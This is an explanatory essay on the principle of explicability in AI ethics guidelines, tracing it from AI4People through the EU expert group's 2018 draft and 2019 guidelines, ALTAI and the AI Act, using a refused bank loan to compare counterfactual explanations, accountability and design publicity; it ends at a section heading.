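# Explicability in AI Ethics Guidelines, and Whether Designers Can Be Held to Explain What Their Systems Do

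## What it means to ask that an AI system be explicable

In AI ethics, explicability is the principle that the people who build and use an AI system should be able to say how it works, and that some person or organisation should be accountable for the way it works. A committee of academics and industry specialists proposed the principle in 2018, and the European Union's expert group on AI adopted it a year later.

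A woman asks her bank for a €20,000 loan. A loan officer enters her income, debts and payment record into a program, which estimates a 9% chance that she will fail to repay. The bank turns down anyone above 6%, so the officer refuses the loan, and she asks why. The officer can account for the 6%, because people at the bank chose it. The 9% is harder to account for. It came from a model that another company built from the records of several hundred thousand earlier borrowers, and quite possibly nobody at either company could say what in her application made the estimate 9% rather than 5%.

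The company that built the model is the developer (many writers say "designer" and mean the same). The bank is the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. The applicant is the decision recipient, the person about whom someone makes a decision with the system's help. The regulator is the public authority that supervises the bank and can press it to justify how it lends. A bank that builds its own model is both developer and deployer, but many banks buy theirs. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that outside suppliers accounted for a third of all AI uses. Three quarters of the firms surveyed already used AI, up from 58% two years earlier. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF), describes AI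 as fast becoming a central part of the financial system.

The demand for explicability comes from ethics guidelines, documents in which a public body, profession, company or charity sets out how it thinks people ought to build and use AI. Guidelines are not legally binding. The applicant cannot sue her bank for ignoring one, and the regulator cannot fine the bank for it, unless a statute imposes the same duty. Those who write guidelines know this and aim for more than legal compliance. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced explicability, likens obeying the law to playing by the rules of a game, and acting ethically to playing it well. In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) also hoped that legislators and standards bodies would later work within the ethical framework. They worried that, with so many lists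 in circulation, organisations would choose whichever principles suited them.

### Written rules and trained models

Banks used rules to reject applicants long before anyone trained a model, and the rules were seldom mysterious. Suppose a bank refuses every applicant whose monthly debt payments exceed 40% of monthly income. People chose that ratio and the 40% limit, and a programmer wrote both into the software. Large programs can still puzzle the people who maintain them, but David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who spent 20 years as a software engineer, told Scientific American that an insider can usually work out what conventional software is doing. For example, if a website drops in Google's search ranking, someone at Google will have a good idea why.

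A trained model is built differently. The developer collects past applications and the outcome of each loan, and chooses a calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights are arbitrary at first, so the estimates are worthless. The training program runs a past application through the calculation, compares the estimate with what the borrower did, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times, until the estimates are good enough to use. People choose the data, the form of the calculation and the measure of error, but nobody specifies that missed payments matter, or how much.

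Training does not by itself make a model opaque. A simple credit model multiplies each fact about the applicant by one weight and adds up the results:

score = (w₁ × income) + (w₂ × debt) + (w₃ × missed payments) + …

A last step turns the score into a probability. With a dozen weights, a reader can see that one more missed payment changes the score by w₃, whatever else is in the file. Such a model is interpretable because its own weights serve as the explanation.

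In a neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, data pass through layers of connected nodes, and training adjusts the strength, or weight, of each connection (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Each node in the first layer may combine all the facts about the applicant, and each later layer combines the results of the one before. By the end, no single weight corresponds to income or debt, and the effect of a missed payment on the estimate depends on everything else in the application. The developer's engineers can print out every weight and still be unable to explain the estimate to the woman at the bank. Secrecy is a separate problem, since a company can withhold a readable model or publish an unreadable one in full.

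Developers of the largest models acknowledge that they do not fully understand how their systems work. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the developers of Claude wrote that the strategies such a model learns in training "arrive inscrutable to us". They had expected to show that Claude composed rhyming verse word by word, without planning ahead, but when they examined its internal workings, they found that it selected the rhyme before beginning the line. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compares the work to growing a plant, because developers set the conditions but do not design the internal mechanisms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, still described the inner workings of general-purpose models as poorly understood. In finance, foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that firms adapt to their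 own tasks, already made up 17% of the AI uses that the Bank of England counted in 2024.

### Where the word comes from

AI4People was a forum on the social impact of AI that began work in February 2018, with a scientific committee of twelve led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Many lists of AI principles existed by then, and the committee compared six of them instead of drafting another from scratch. According to Floridi and Cowls, each document had to be no more than three years old, concern AI's effect on society as a whole rather than on one industry, and come from a reputable body with a varied membership and at least national reach.

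| Document | Who issued it, and when | Its word for the demand to understand AI and hold it to account |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles | Future of Life Institute, with the attendees of a conference in January 2017 | transparency |
| Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI | University of Montreal, after a forum in November 2017 | none quoted |
| *Ethically Aligned Design*, second version | IEEE, the engineers' association, December 2017 | transparency and accountability |
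| Statement on AI, robotics and "autonomous" systems | European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, March 2018 | accountability (2018 paper); transparency (2019 paper) |
| *AI in the UK* | House of Lords committee, April 2018 | intelligibility |
| Tenets | Partnership on AI, a body of companies, academics and civil society groups | understandable and interpretable |

The six lists came to 47 principles after Floridi and colleagues left out five of the 23 Asilomar principles, because they dealt with the conduct of research, and kept only three of the Partnership's eight tenets. They compared the 47 with four principles long used in medicine and medical ethics: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (avoid harm), autonomy (respect people's power to decide for themselves) and justice, which in medicine mostly concerns who gets which treatment. These four covered most of what was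 in the 47. But all six documents also called for people to be able to understand how AI systems reach decisions and to hold someone to account for them, and the medical principles did not cover this.

Floridi and colleagues proposed a fifth principle, explicability, to cover what the other four left out, and they thought those four depended on it. They defined it as intelligibility ("How does it work?") and accountability ("Who is responsible for the way it works?"). A later paper adds that systems must be intelligible to laypeople, such as a business's customers, as well as to experts, such as engineers.

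Explicability combines two demands that the source documents had sometimes kept separate. Both are still visible in the table. In 2018 the committee listed the European ethics group's statement under "accountability", and a year later Floridi and Cowls listed the same statement under "transparency".

Concern about explicability included lending from the beginning. Floridi and colleagues cite automated decisions about creditworthiness and parole when they warn against a "black box" mentality, the habit of treating AI decisions as beyond human understanding and so beyond control. They feared that people would stop taking responsibility. One of their 20 recommendations is a framework that would let individuals get what the woman at the bank is asking for, "a factual, direct, and clear explanation of the decision-making process" behind socially significant decisions, especially when something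 has gone wrong.

### The neighbouring words

People use several other words in the same breath as explicability, and often in its place. In the loan case they come apart.

Explainability, a narrower idea than explicability, is the ability to give an understandable account of a system's output or of the human decisions behind it. The bank has it if the officer can tell the applicant that two missed payments last spring counted most against them, and that the lending committee set the limit at 6% because the bank loses money on riskier loans. The bank lacks it if the officer can only read out the 9%. Explicability also requires telling the applicant who is responsible for the model, which the officer has not done in either case.

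Transparency means openness about a system's data, workings, purpose and limits. A transparent bank might tell every applicant beforehand that a model will score her, which records it will use, and that its estimates are less reliable for people with short credit histories. She could read all of that and still not know why her own score was nine. Even official texts use the term loosely. The summary of the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) puts the explanation of decisions under the heading of transparency, along with openness about data and business models. A bank that promises "transparency" may therefore mean that it will give reasons for its decisions, or only that it will provide general information about its system.

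Traceability means keeping records. The bank keeps the application as the officer typed it, the version of the model in use that day, the estimate and the officer's name. If the officer entered the applicant's monthly income as her annual income, making her look twelve times poorer than she is, someone could use these records to find the mistake in minutes without understanding the model. Auditability means that others can assess the algorithms, the data and the design process. The regulator could run ten thousand old applications through the model and check whether women get worse estimates than men with the same finances. The regulator would learn something about the model this way, though the applicant might never hear of it.

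Accountability, the second half of explicability, is about people. It is rooted in answerability, which means that others may properly demand reasons from a person. Answerability is separate from blame and compensation, though the three often occur together. The bank's head of lending may owe the applicant reasons and a second look at her file without having done anything wrong, and an insurer may pay for the bank's mistakes but owe her no reasons.

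### One half without the other

Suppose the bank had used no model, only a rule that it refuses anyone who has lived at their address for less than three years. The applicant moved last summer, so she is refused. She asks who chose three years and who could make an exception. The officer refers her to head office, where she is told that the figure came with the software. The software company replies that any bank is free to change it. Both answers are true, and although she understands the decision completely, she has nobody with whom she can contest it.

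Suppose the bank uses the neural network again, and the refusal letter names its head of lending. He chose the model and read its test results before the bank started using it. He reopens files when applicants complain, can overturn a refusal, and answers the regulator's questions, but he cannot explain why this applicant's figure was nine.

His position is not unusual. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that nearly half of the UK financial firms that use AI have only a "partial understanding" of it, based on a Bank of England survey of 118 firms. Tom Mutton told a UK Parliament committee on the Bank's behalf that only 34% of management felt they fully grasped the complexities of the models they were using. The firms were describing themselves, so the share with a full understanding may well be lower.

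His accountability is worth less than it seems if Floridi and Cowls are right that holding someone to account for a bad outcome takes "adequate understanding of why this outcome arose". He can answer for choosing the model and keeping it in service, but for this refusal he can offer only a review, not a reason. Still, the review might get the applicant her €20,000, whereas a clear explanation of the three-year rule would not.

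The definition requires both intelligibility and accountability, so neither version of the bank meets it. The bank with the address rule could fix this right away by putting someone in charge of the rule, but the bank with the neural network has to find a way to explain its model or use a simpler one for lending.

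## How the EU expert group framed the requirement

The European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (the Expert Group) in June 2018 and gave it nine months to write ethics guidelines. Its 52 members came from companies, universities, trade unions, consumer bodies and campaign groups. Four of them, Raja Chatila, Virginia Dignum, Luciano Floridi and Francesca Rossi, also co-wrote the AI4People paper that introduced explicability. The Expert Group published a draft in December 2018 and the final text in April 2019. Both contain a principle of explicability, but the woman whose bank refused her a loan could ask for rather different things under each.

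### The draft of December 2018

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) contains all five AI4People principles and gives each a short label, such as "Do Good" for beneficence and "Operate transparently" for explicability. A footnote credits AI4People with the word "explicability" but describes the principle as intelligibility plus explainability, whereas AI4People had paired intelligibility with accountability.

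Operating transparently covered both the technology and the business behind it. People with different levels of expertise should be able to understand and audit the system, and audits should cover the data supply chain as well as the algorithm. People should also know what the developer and the deployer intend. For the applicant, that might mean learning whether the bank uses its model only to avoid bad loans or also to steer people like her towards more expensive ones.

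The group called explicability a precondition for informed consent, an idea best known from medicine, where doctors have to tell patients enough for them to accept or refuse a treatment. Someone who doesn't know what a system does can hardly agree to it meaningfully. Under a separate principle, autonomy, the group gave users the right to know that they are dealing with AI, to opt out and to withdraw.

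The draft's most concrete provision let people, alone or together, request evidence of the "baseline parameters and instructions" behind an AI decision, which the Expert Group explained as what the system was trying to predict, or the factors involved in the prediction. They could ask the organisation using the system, the developer, or another company in the supply chain, so the applicant could have written to her bank or to the software company. It is unclear what she would have received. "Factors" could mean everything the model takes into account, in which case every applicant would get the same list, or it could mean whatever raised her own estimate to 9%, which would give her an explanation. The group also did not say that anyone had to reply.

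Later in the draft, the group set a higher standard for systems that weigh heavily on people's lives, wanting laypersons to grasp "the causality of the algorithmic decision-making process". A checklist for developers and deployers includes whether users can question a decision in order to understand fully its purpose, its origin and the data behind it. Another item covers the other decisions that would result from different cases, which comes close to a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to change to produce a different output. Yet on the page after the sentence about laypersons, the group described explaining neural networks as "still an open challenge", so it was asking for the public to understand a chain of causes that engineers themselves could not trace.

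### Comments and revision

The draft drew more than 500 comments in six weeks. One long response came from a group of Swiss researchers and AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that monitors automated decision-making. Loi (2019), its principal author, doubted in *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework* that transparency has much to do with trust. Trusting someone means relying on them without checking what they do, and people who trust a system seldom ask how it works. If so, trust is a poor reason for demanding explanations. The applicant wants to know why the bank refused her, and would want to know just as much if she trusted the bank completely.

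Loi also found the draft inconsistent about consent. In a passage on identifying people by their faces or voices, the Expert Group had conceded that consumers online "give consent without consideration", but it treated informed consent as one of the values that make AI trustworthy. Opting out is also of little use in lending, because a person who refuses to let anyone score her creditworthiness may be unable to get credit at all.

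Keeping a full record of every decision could conflict with trade secrets and with the privacy of the people in the records. Publishing how a model works could help better-informed applicants tailor their answers to it, putting everyone else at a disadvantage. Loi, who was not arguing for secrecy, objected that regulators would face these conflicts and that the draft contained no procedure for settling them, or even for deciding which principle should come first when people disagree.

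Another objection concerns the draft's definition of AI as systems that act in the physical or digital world. Loi pointed out that many statistical models only advise a human, as the bank's model advises the loan officer. The group's separate paper on the definition of AI deals with this by counting a recommendation to a human decision-maker as a decision.

Smuha (2019), the lawyer who coordinated the group's work, describes the revision in a personal capacity in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. She reports that commenters asked what to do when principles conflict, and the group added a section on trade-offs. Others complained that the draft mixed up law and ethics and could encourage "ethics-washing", the use of voluntary principles to avoid binding rules. A small legal task force reviewed the text to remove that risk, and the group separated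 "lawful" from "ethical" in its definition of trustworthy AI.

AlgorithmWatch had also objected to the membership, counting 24 business representatives, 17 academics and only 5 people from civil society. Smuha replies that the group adopted its text by consensus, so no bloc could impose its views, and that members did not divide along those lines on the most disputed points. All 52 members signed, and none used their right to attach a dissenting opinion. This is a fair answer to the charge that business dictated the text, but a consensus rule also lets any member hold out for softer wording. The final clause on explicability does contain some soft wording, and Smuha does not discuss how it got there.

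Smuha calls the complaint that the guidelines bind nobody misplaced, because the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines and expert groups have no power to make law. This answers the complaint against the group, but not against the Commission. In June 2019 the same experts recommended considering binding rules for systems that could significantly affect people's lives. Smuha's examples of the duties they had in mind include traceability, auditability and oversight before a system goes into use, but not a duty to explain individual decisions.

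### The clause of April 2019

The group presented its final text on 8 April 2019, and the European Commission has since published it on its website in 23 languages. The text sets out four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The group dropped beneficence after what Smuha describes as one of its most controversial discussions. It kept explicability but removed the principle's label and changed most of the wording.

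The group now asks for transparent processes, open communication about what a system can do and what it is for, and decisions that are explainable, "to the extent possible", to "those directly and indirectly affected". The qualifier applies only to explaining decisions, which makes sense, since a bank can always tell applicants that a model will score them and how often such scores turn out wrong. By April, the group was using the phrase to limit the principle. In the draft, it had appeared in engineering advice that developers should, to the extent possible, design systems so that someone can trace individual decisions back to their inputs.

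It is unclear who counts as "indirectly affected." The term could include the applicant's partner, who would have shared the car she meant to buy with the loan. The bank would then have to explain the refusal to him without disclosing her finances, and the group gives no advice on how to do that.

The principle no longer mentions informed consent. The group instead argues that explanations are needed because, without such information, "a decision cannot be duly contested". This moves the main use of an explanation from before a decision, when people consent, to after it, when they may want to contest it. The applicant is already at that later stage. She agreed to the scoring because she needed the money, and now she has no way to tell whether the refusal was a mistake.

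A footnote connects explicability and responsibility with Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which entitles people whose rights under EU law have been violated to an effective remedy before a court and to a fair hearing. The applicant has no right to a loan, but she does have a right not to be refused one because she is a woman. If the bank gives no reasons, she may never suspect that it refused her on that ground.

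The group then concedes that an explanation of why a model produced a particular output, "and what combination of input factors contributed to that", is not always possible. The quoted phrase is the closest the clause comes to defining explanation. By that definition, she would need to hear which facts about her counted and how they combined, not how the network's layers processed her application.

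For these "black box" cases, the group says that other measures, such as traceability, auditability and communication about the system's capabilities, "may be required, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights". With these measures, a bank could find a mistyped income in its records, or learn from an audit that its model disadvantages women. But the model could still misjudge the applicant even if its inputs are correct and it treats men and women alike. It might, for example, count her move last summer as a sign of trouble when she moved for a better job. The measures would probably not reveal that error, and she would be left with a decision that, by the group's own reasoning, she cannot duly contest.

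Whether the substitutes are enough therefore depends largely on how the proviso about fundamental rights is read. On a weak reading, it adds nothing, because the bank must respect those rights anyway. If it is read together with Article 47, a system that gives people no way to discover and challenge a violation of their rights would fail the proviso, however good its records, and the substitutes would not be enough. This stronger reading fits better with what the group wrote about contesting decisions, but the clause does not require a bank to adopt it.

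Under the last sentence of the clause, how much explicability a system needs depends heavily on the context and on how severe the consequences are if the output is "erroneous or otherwise inaccurate". In the group's example, inaccurate shopping recommendations raise little ethical concern, whereas a system that evaluates whether to release a convicted offender on parole raises a great deal. The draft had similarly contrasted recommending songs with recommending critical medical treatment, but it used the contrast to show how context matters for the guidelines in general. Loans fall somewhere between shopping and parole. AI4People had mentioned creditworthiness and parole together, which suggests that loans are closer to parole.

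Severity here means the harm that a wrong output would do. This leaves out what a person might want from an explanation of a correct output. If the 9% estimate is sound, the refusal involves no error, but the applicant may still want to know whether to pay off her credit card or wait until her missed payments are further in the past.

The clause also leaves unclear what should happen when an error would have severe consequences but the system's outputs can't be explained. An opaque model for parole decisions is one example, because a prisoner has a great deal to lose from a wrong output and nobody can give him reasons for it. The clause could be read to mean either that the prison service must make do with the substitutes or that it must not use the model.

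| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of principles | five | four, without beneficence |
| Why explicability matters | citizens' trust; informed consent | users' trust; contesting decisions |
| What people can ask for under the principle | evidence of the parameters and instructions behind a decision | decisions explainable "to the extent possible" |
| Who might have to answer | the organisation, the developer or another party in the supply chain | the principle names nobody |
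| Accountability | part of the principle | under fairness, and as a separate requirement |
| When no explanation is possible | the principle has no provision for it | traceability, auditability, communication about capabilities |

The final version moved accountability from explicability to fairness. Accountability had been half of AI4People's definition of explicability, and the draft still included a sentence asking for accountability measures, but the final clause on explicability does not mention who is responsible. The group now writes under fairness that people must be able to contest decisions, and that the entity accountable for a decision must be identifiable so that they can. The bank that could name nobody responsible for its three-year address rule would satisfy the 2019 clause on explicability but fail the principle of fairness.

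### Transparency and accountability as requirements

The group derived seven requirements from the four principles for people to apply in practice. Most of the demand for explanation comes under two of them, transparency and accountability.

Transparency begins with traceability, which means that developers and deployers should document the data, how they were gathered and labelled, the algorithms, and the system's decisions. In its draft, the group warned that traceability can show how a decision came about but not always why. The final text omits this warning and presents traceability as an aid to explainability, which is true but slightly more optimistic.

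The group now defines explainability as covering both "the technical processes of an AI system and the related human decisions". On the technical side, humans should be able to understand and trace the system's decisions. The group admits that there may be a trade-off between explainability and accuracy, though some computer scientists think the two conflict less often than people assume.

Where a system has a significant impact on people's lives, it should be possible "to demand a suitable explanation" of its decision-making process. The explanation should be timely and suit the person who asks, whether a layperson, a regulator or a researcher. This restores some of what the principle lost. The draft's request for parameters is still missing, but people can demand an explanation, and the sentence that says so omits the phrase "to the extent possible". However, an explanation of the process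 can be less specific than an explanation of the output. The bank could describe in general terms how it scores applicants and claim to have explained its decision-making process without telling the woman anything more about her own 9%.

The group is more demanding about human choices. It says explanations should be available for the extent of the system's influence on the organisation's decisions, the design choices, and the reasons for deploying it. So the bank should be able to say whether its officers ever depart from the model's estimate, why it set the limit at 6%, and what it expected to gain by replacing an older, simpler model. People made all these choices, so the opacity of a neural network does not excuse a failure to explain them.

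The remaining part of transparency is communication. People have a right to know that they are dealing with an AI system. Developers and deployers should tell users about its capabilities and limits, including how accurate it is, in a way that suits how the system is used.

Accountability involves audits, reports of harm, trade-offs and redress. Independent auditors should be able to examine any system that affects fundamental rights. The group adds that auditability does not always require a company to make its business model or intellectual property public, which partly addresses Loi's worry about trade secrets. Organisations should also be able to report on the actions and decisions that contributed to an outcome, and to respond to its consequences.

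Unlike the clause on explicability, the section on trade-offs, which Smuha traces to the comments on the draft, sets out what an organisation should do when it gives up some explainability for accuracy. It should acknowledge the trade-off openly, assess the effect on people's rights, document its reasons, and answer for the choice. If it finds no ethically acceptable trade-off, the use of the system "should not proceed in that form". This would rule out an opaque model for parole decisions if the loss of reasons were unacceptable, and it might do the same in lending. If using the neural network instead of a model with a dozen weights meant three fewer bad loans in every thousand, the head of lending would have to write down why that gain justified leaving refused applicants without reasons, and keep the decision under review.

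The section sets no threshold, so two banks could look at the same three loans in a thousand, record their reasons, and reach opposite conclusions.

### The assessment list

The guidelines came with a list of questions for organisations to ask themselves. Smuha reports that the group wanted to test the list on a few uses of AI before publication but ran out of time, so the European Commission agreed to a pilot, which ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019. In its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)168* (2019), the Commission wrote that stakeholders had generally welcomed the practical nature of the guidelines. But the Commission issued the memorandum on the day the guidelines came out, so it cannot have known much about how they worked in practice.

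The pilot version included searching questions about explainability: whether developers had tried to use the simplest and most interpretable model possible for the task, whether they had designed the system with interpretability in mind from the start, and whether they had assessed why the organisation was deploying it in this area. A bank that worked through these questions would have had to consider the dozen-weight model before buying a neural network.

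In July 2020 the group presented the final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), which the European Commission describes as a self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers. The section on explainability repeats the 2019 clause almost word for word, including the concession about black boxes and the substitutes, but replaces "explicability" with "explainability". Developers and deployers then answer whether they explained the AI system's decisions to users, and whether they continuously survey users to find out if they understand those decisions.

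The second is an improvement because it tests whether anyone understood the explanation. But the question about the simplest possible model is gone. The questions also refer to "users", although their introduction refers to everyone directly and indirectly affected. The user of the bank's model is the loan officer. ALTAI's glossary uses "subject" for someone a system affects, such as an applicant for benefits. A bank could train its officers to understand the scores, survey them every month and answer yes to both questions without explaining anything to an applicant.

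The glossary also defines accountability as being responsible for one's actions and their consequences, and being able to explain one's "aims, motivations, and reasons". This is close to answerability, and it concerns people's reasons. The head of lending can explain why he bought an inscrutable neural network, what he knew about its errors and why he thought them tolerable. Under this definition he can be fully accountable even if no one can explain the applicant's 9%.

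### The guidelines in the AI Act

The EU adopted the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, in 2024. Recital 27 of the Act refers to the 2019 guidelines. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose and create no duties by themselves. The Act's binding rules on explanation are in its articles.

The recital describes the guidelines as "seven non-binding ethical principles". These are the group's seven requirements, renamed, and the four principles from which the group derived them do not appear. Smuha notes that the Commission had already declared its support for the seven requirements in April 2019. The word "explicability" is therefore gone, and what remains of the idea is in the recital's definition of transparency. Under that definition, there should be "appropriate traceability and explainability", people should know when they are interacting with AI, developers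 should tell deployers what a system can and cannot do, and affected persons should learn about their rights. The recital also lists accountability, the only one of the seven it does not define.

Legislators wanted the seven requirements to serve as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct, and encouraged standards bodies and companies to take them into account. They also wrote that people should translate all seven into the design and use of AI models "when possible", the qualifier that the Expert Group had attached to explaining decisions.

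### Who owes the explanation, and who judges what is possible

The applicant asks her bank for the reasons behind its decision on her loan. The bank says that it bought the model and that only the software company knows how it works. The software company says that it has no relationship with her and made no decision about her loan. The draft guidelines at least listed both among those she could write to. The final guidelines make the developer responsible for applying the requirements during design, and the deployer responsible for ensuring that the systems it uses meet them. People outside these organisations should be able to ask both to do so. Neither version settles who has to answer the applicant.

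The principle of fairness suggests that the duty to explain falls on the bank, since the bank made the decision and must be identifiable as accountable for it. This seems right, but it leaves the duty with the party that knows less about the model. To meet it, the bank would need the developer to pass on much more than a statement of the system's capabilities and limits. The group did not say that developers owe their customers this information.

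The other gap is that whether an explanation is "possible" could be judged before or after the bank chooses a model. Once the bank has installed a neural network, it can truthfully report that it cannot say why the estimate was 9%. Before then, it could have bought a model with a dozen weights, which would have made an explanation possible. The 2019 clause refers to a model that "has generated" an output, so a bank can take the model as given and ask only what someone can explain about it now. The pilot question about the simplest model implied that possibility should be judged before the purchase, but ALTAI has no such question. If it is judged afterward, a company can reduce what it has to explain by buying a more opaque model.

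A specialist might be able to find out in three weeks which factors raised this applicant's estimate. But the guidelines also don't help to decide whether an explanation counts as possible if it costs more than the bank would earn on the loan.

In practice the organisation decides for itself, because ALTAI is a self-assessment. The bank that fills it in also gains from a more accurate model and saves money on explanations. Independent auditors could check its answer, and the guidelines call for such audits where fundamental rights are at stake. But the group asked auditors to assess algorithms, data and design processes, not whether the bank could have given the woman a reason.

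## What has to be explained, and to whom

People who ask for an explanation rarely specify what they want explained. When a bank refuses an application, the applicant might want to know what the bank's system did with it, what the refusal will lead to, or what the bank and its supplier have done about the chance that the system is wrong.

To explain what the system did, the bank has to tell her what the output was, which facts about her went into it and where they came from, how the output led to the decision, and what would have changed that decision. The step from output to decision is easy to forget, but the same 9% estimate would have got her the loan at a bank with a limit of 10%.

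An account of the consequences starts with whether the refusal will show on the applicant's credit record and when she can apply again. It also covers everyone else the system scores, including how many people the bank refuses who would have repaid, and whether they tend to be young, foreign or female. To give a complete account, the bank would have to admit that it cannot know all of this, because it never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

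The developer and the bank should also be able to list the failures they expected, the tests they ran, what they changed as a result, which risks they left in place, and who authorized leaving them. They should be able to say what the system does with an application it is likely to misjudge. For a 19-year-old with no credit history, one lender's software might return an estimate without a warning, while another's might withhold the estimate and send the file to an officer.

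Researchers have mostly concentrated on what systems do. In *Exploring Explainability*, Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021) reviewed 229 papers and found nine aspects of a system that people might want explained, including its internal parameters, decisions and accuracy. Accuracy has some bearing on risk, but none of the nine covers what happened to people after the system acted.

### Five answers to "why?"

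Even when the question is only about the decision, "why?" has several answers. They are easiest to tell apart under a simple rule, so suppose the bank has no model and refuses anyone whose monthly debt payments exceed 40% of monthly income. The applicant earns €2,400 a month and pays €1,080 on her debts:

1,080 ÷ 2,400 = 0.45, or 45%

The bank refuses her, and she asks why.

One way to explain a refusal is to describe the mechanism. The program divides the applicant's payments by her income, compares the result with 0.40 and issues a refusal. Another is to list the factors that affected the decision, which were her payments and income and nothing else in her file. The two explanations are nearly the same for a rule this short, but they can differ greatly for a neural network. A tester who changed one fact at a time might find that missed payments affected the network's decision without tracing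 any of its calculations.

She may instead want a justification, a reason to think the refusal was right. The bank might show her that borrowers above 40% default three times as often as those below it. A justification is different from the reasons people had for choosing the rule. Perhaps the lending committee copied the 40% limit from a competitor in 2011 and nobody has looked at it since. The limit could still be a good one, but the bank would be defending it on grounds the committee never considered.

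Or she may be asking who is responsible: who set the limit, who applied it to her, and who could make an exception.

### What a counterfactual leaves out

The bank can easily work out what would have changed its decision. If her income stays the same, her payments must come down to 0.40 × 2,400 = €960. If her payments stay the same, her income must rise to 1,080 ÷ 0.40 = €2,700. So the bank could write that it refused her because she pays €1,080 a month on debts, and that it would have lent her the money if she had paid €960 a month.

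*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes that organisations give a counterfactual explanation to anyone who asks about an automated decision, whether or not the law requires it. In its general form, the explanation is that a person received score *p* because certain facts had certain values, and would have received score *p′* if those facts had been different and everything else had stayed the same. It is meant to help people understand a decision, contest it, or change something to get a better one next time. Because a counterfactual describes how the output depends on facts about the person, the organisation does not have to explain how the model works and reveals few of its trade secrets.

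There are usually many counterfactuals to choose from. The applicant would also pass with an income of €2,550 and payments of €1,020. Wachter and colleagues start from the smallest change that would alter the result, but what counts as smallest depends on how one measures it. In euros, €120 less in payments is a smaller change than €300 more in income. In their experiments, they divided each change by how much that fact typically varies between people (its median absolute deviation) and added up the results:

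distance = (change in payments ÷ typical variation in payments) + (change in income ÷ typical variation in income)

If payments typically vary by €200 and incomes by €600, the cut in payments has a distance of 120 ÷ 200 = 0.6 and the rise in income has one of 300 ÷ 600 = 0.5. The rise in income is now the smaller change, but someone on a fixed salary can't easily make it. For this reason, Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals and taking into account what they can change.

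The applicant now knows what to do. She can check the bank's figures, and might notice that the €1,080 includes a car loan she finished paying off in March. But she still doesn't know why the limit is 40%, who chose it or whether it is fair. A bank with an absurd limit of 10% could give her an equally clear counterfactual, telling her to cut her payments to €240.

Wachter and colleagues argue that a loan applicant can contest a refusal based on her income without knowing why the system uses income. This is right if she thinks the bank has her income wrong. But if the figures are correct and she thinks the rule is unfair to people like her, who own their homes and pay no rent, a counterfactual explanation gives her only the income she would have needed, without a reason for the requirement that she could dispute.

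Fairness is even harder to assess from counterfactual explanations. In "Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box", Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell trained a small neural network to predict law students' grades from their earlier grades, admission test scores and race. For one student, the model would have predicted an average grade if the student had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the test and had been white. A counterfactual can therefore reveal that a model depends on race, but they acknowledge that it does not supply the statistical evidence needed to assess the model for racial bias. A student whose counterfactual mentions only a test score cannot tell from it whether race affected the predictions for other students.

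Even as advice, a counterfactual is more reliable under the 40% rule than under a trained model. If the applicant reaches €2,700 by changing jobs, she will pass the rule, but under a neural network the new job might count against her. The bank could also replace the model before she reapplies. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a company could promise by contract to honour a counterfactual for a fixed period.

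### The process behind the rule

To find out why the limit is 40%, she would have to ask about the people who set it. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, by Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas (2018), makes a broader version of this point. It distinguishes models that people cannot follow from models they can follow but that make no sense to them. Suppose a lender's model has only a dozen weights, and one of them lowers the score of anyone who applies after midnight. The lender can state this rule exactly and show that late applicants default more often. Customers would still wonder what the hour has to do with repaying a loan, and whether the rule is just a way of identifying shift workers.

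The description of the model is already complete, so more detail wouldn't help. Selbst and Barocas propose that developers instead explain the process behind the model by documenting their choices and the reasons for them. The lender's records might show that somebody asked about shift workers, tested how the rule affected them and kept it anyway, or that the time of application was in the data and nobody thought about it. Either would be useful to a customer or a court, although a developer's own record will tend to make the process look more orderly than it was.

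Loi, who had criticised the Expert Group's draft, took up the same problem with Andrea Ferrario and Eleonora Viganò in *Transparency as Design Publicity* (2021). They argue that explanations of single decisions, including counterfactual ones, can mislead the public about whether a model is justified. They propose "design publicity", in which organisations publish the goal a system serves, how the designers turned that goal into something measurable, how well the system achieves it, and the evidence for that. This approach treats a model as something people made for a purpose. It is possible even for an opaque model, because nobody has to trace how the model reached an output.

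For the 40% rule, the bank might publish that it aims to lend to people who can repay comfortably, that it counts three missed payments in two years as failure, and that 2% of the borrowers it accepts fail by that measure. The applicant could then argue about the aim or the measure. But she also wants to know how many of the people the bank refused would have repaid. The 2% figure doesn't measure that, and the bank could find out only by lending to some of them anyway.

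Loi, Ferrario and Viganò also argue that if a system pursues a justifiable goal, achieves it to a justifiable degree and treats everyone consistently, then each of its decisions is justified, even those based on a wrong prediction. They draw on the philosopher John Rawls's idea that a fair procedure can make its results fair. People accept something like this with exams, where a capable student who has a bad day still fails. But students can usually see their marked papers and point out marking mistakes. Design publicity alone would give the applicant a justification for the rule, but she would also need the €1,080 and the €2,400 to check whether the bank had applied it correctly to her.

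### Six types in the UK guidance

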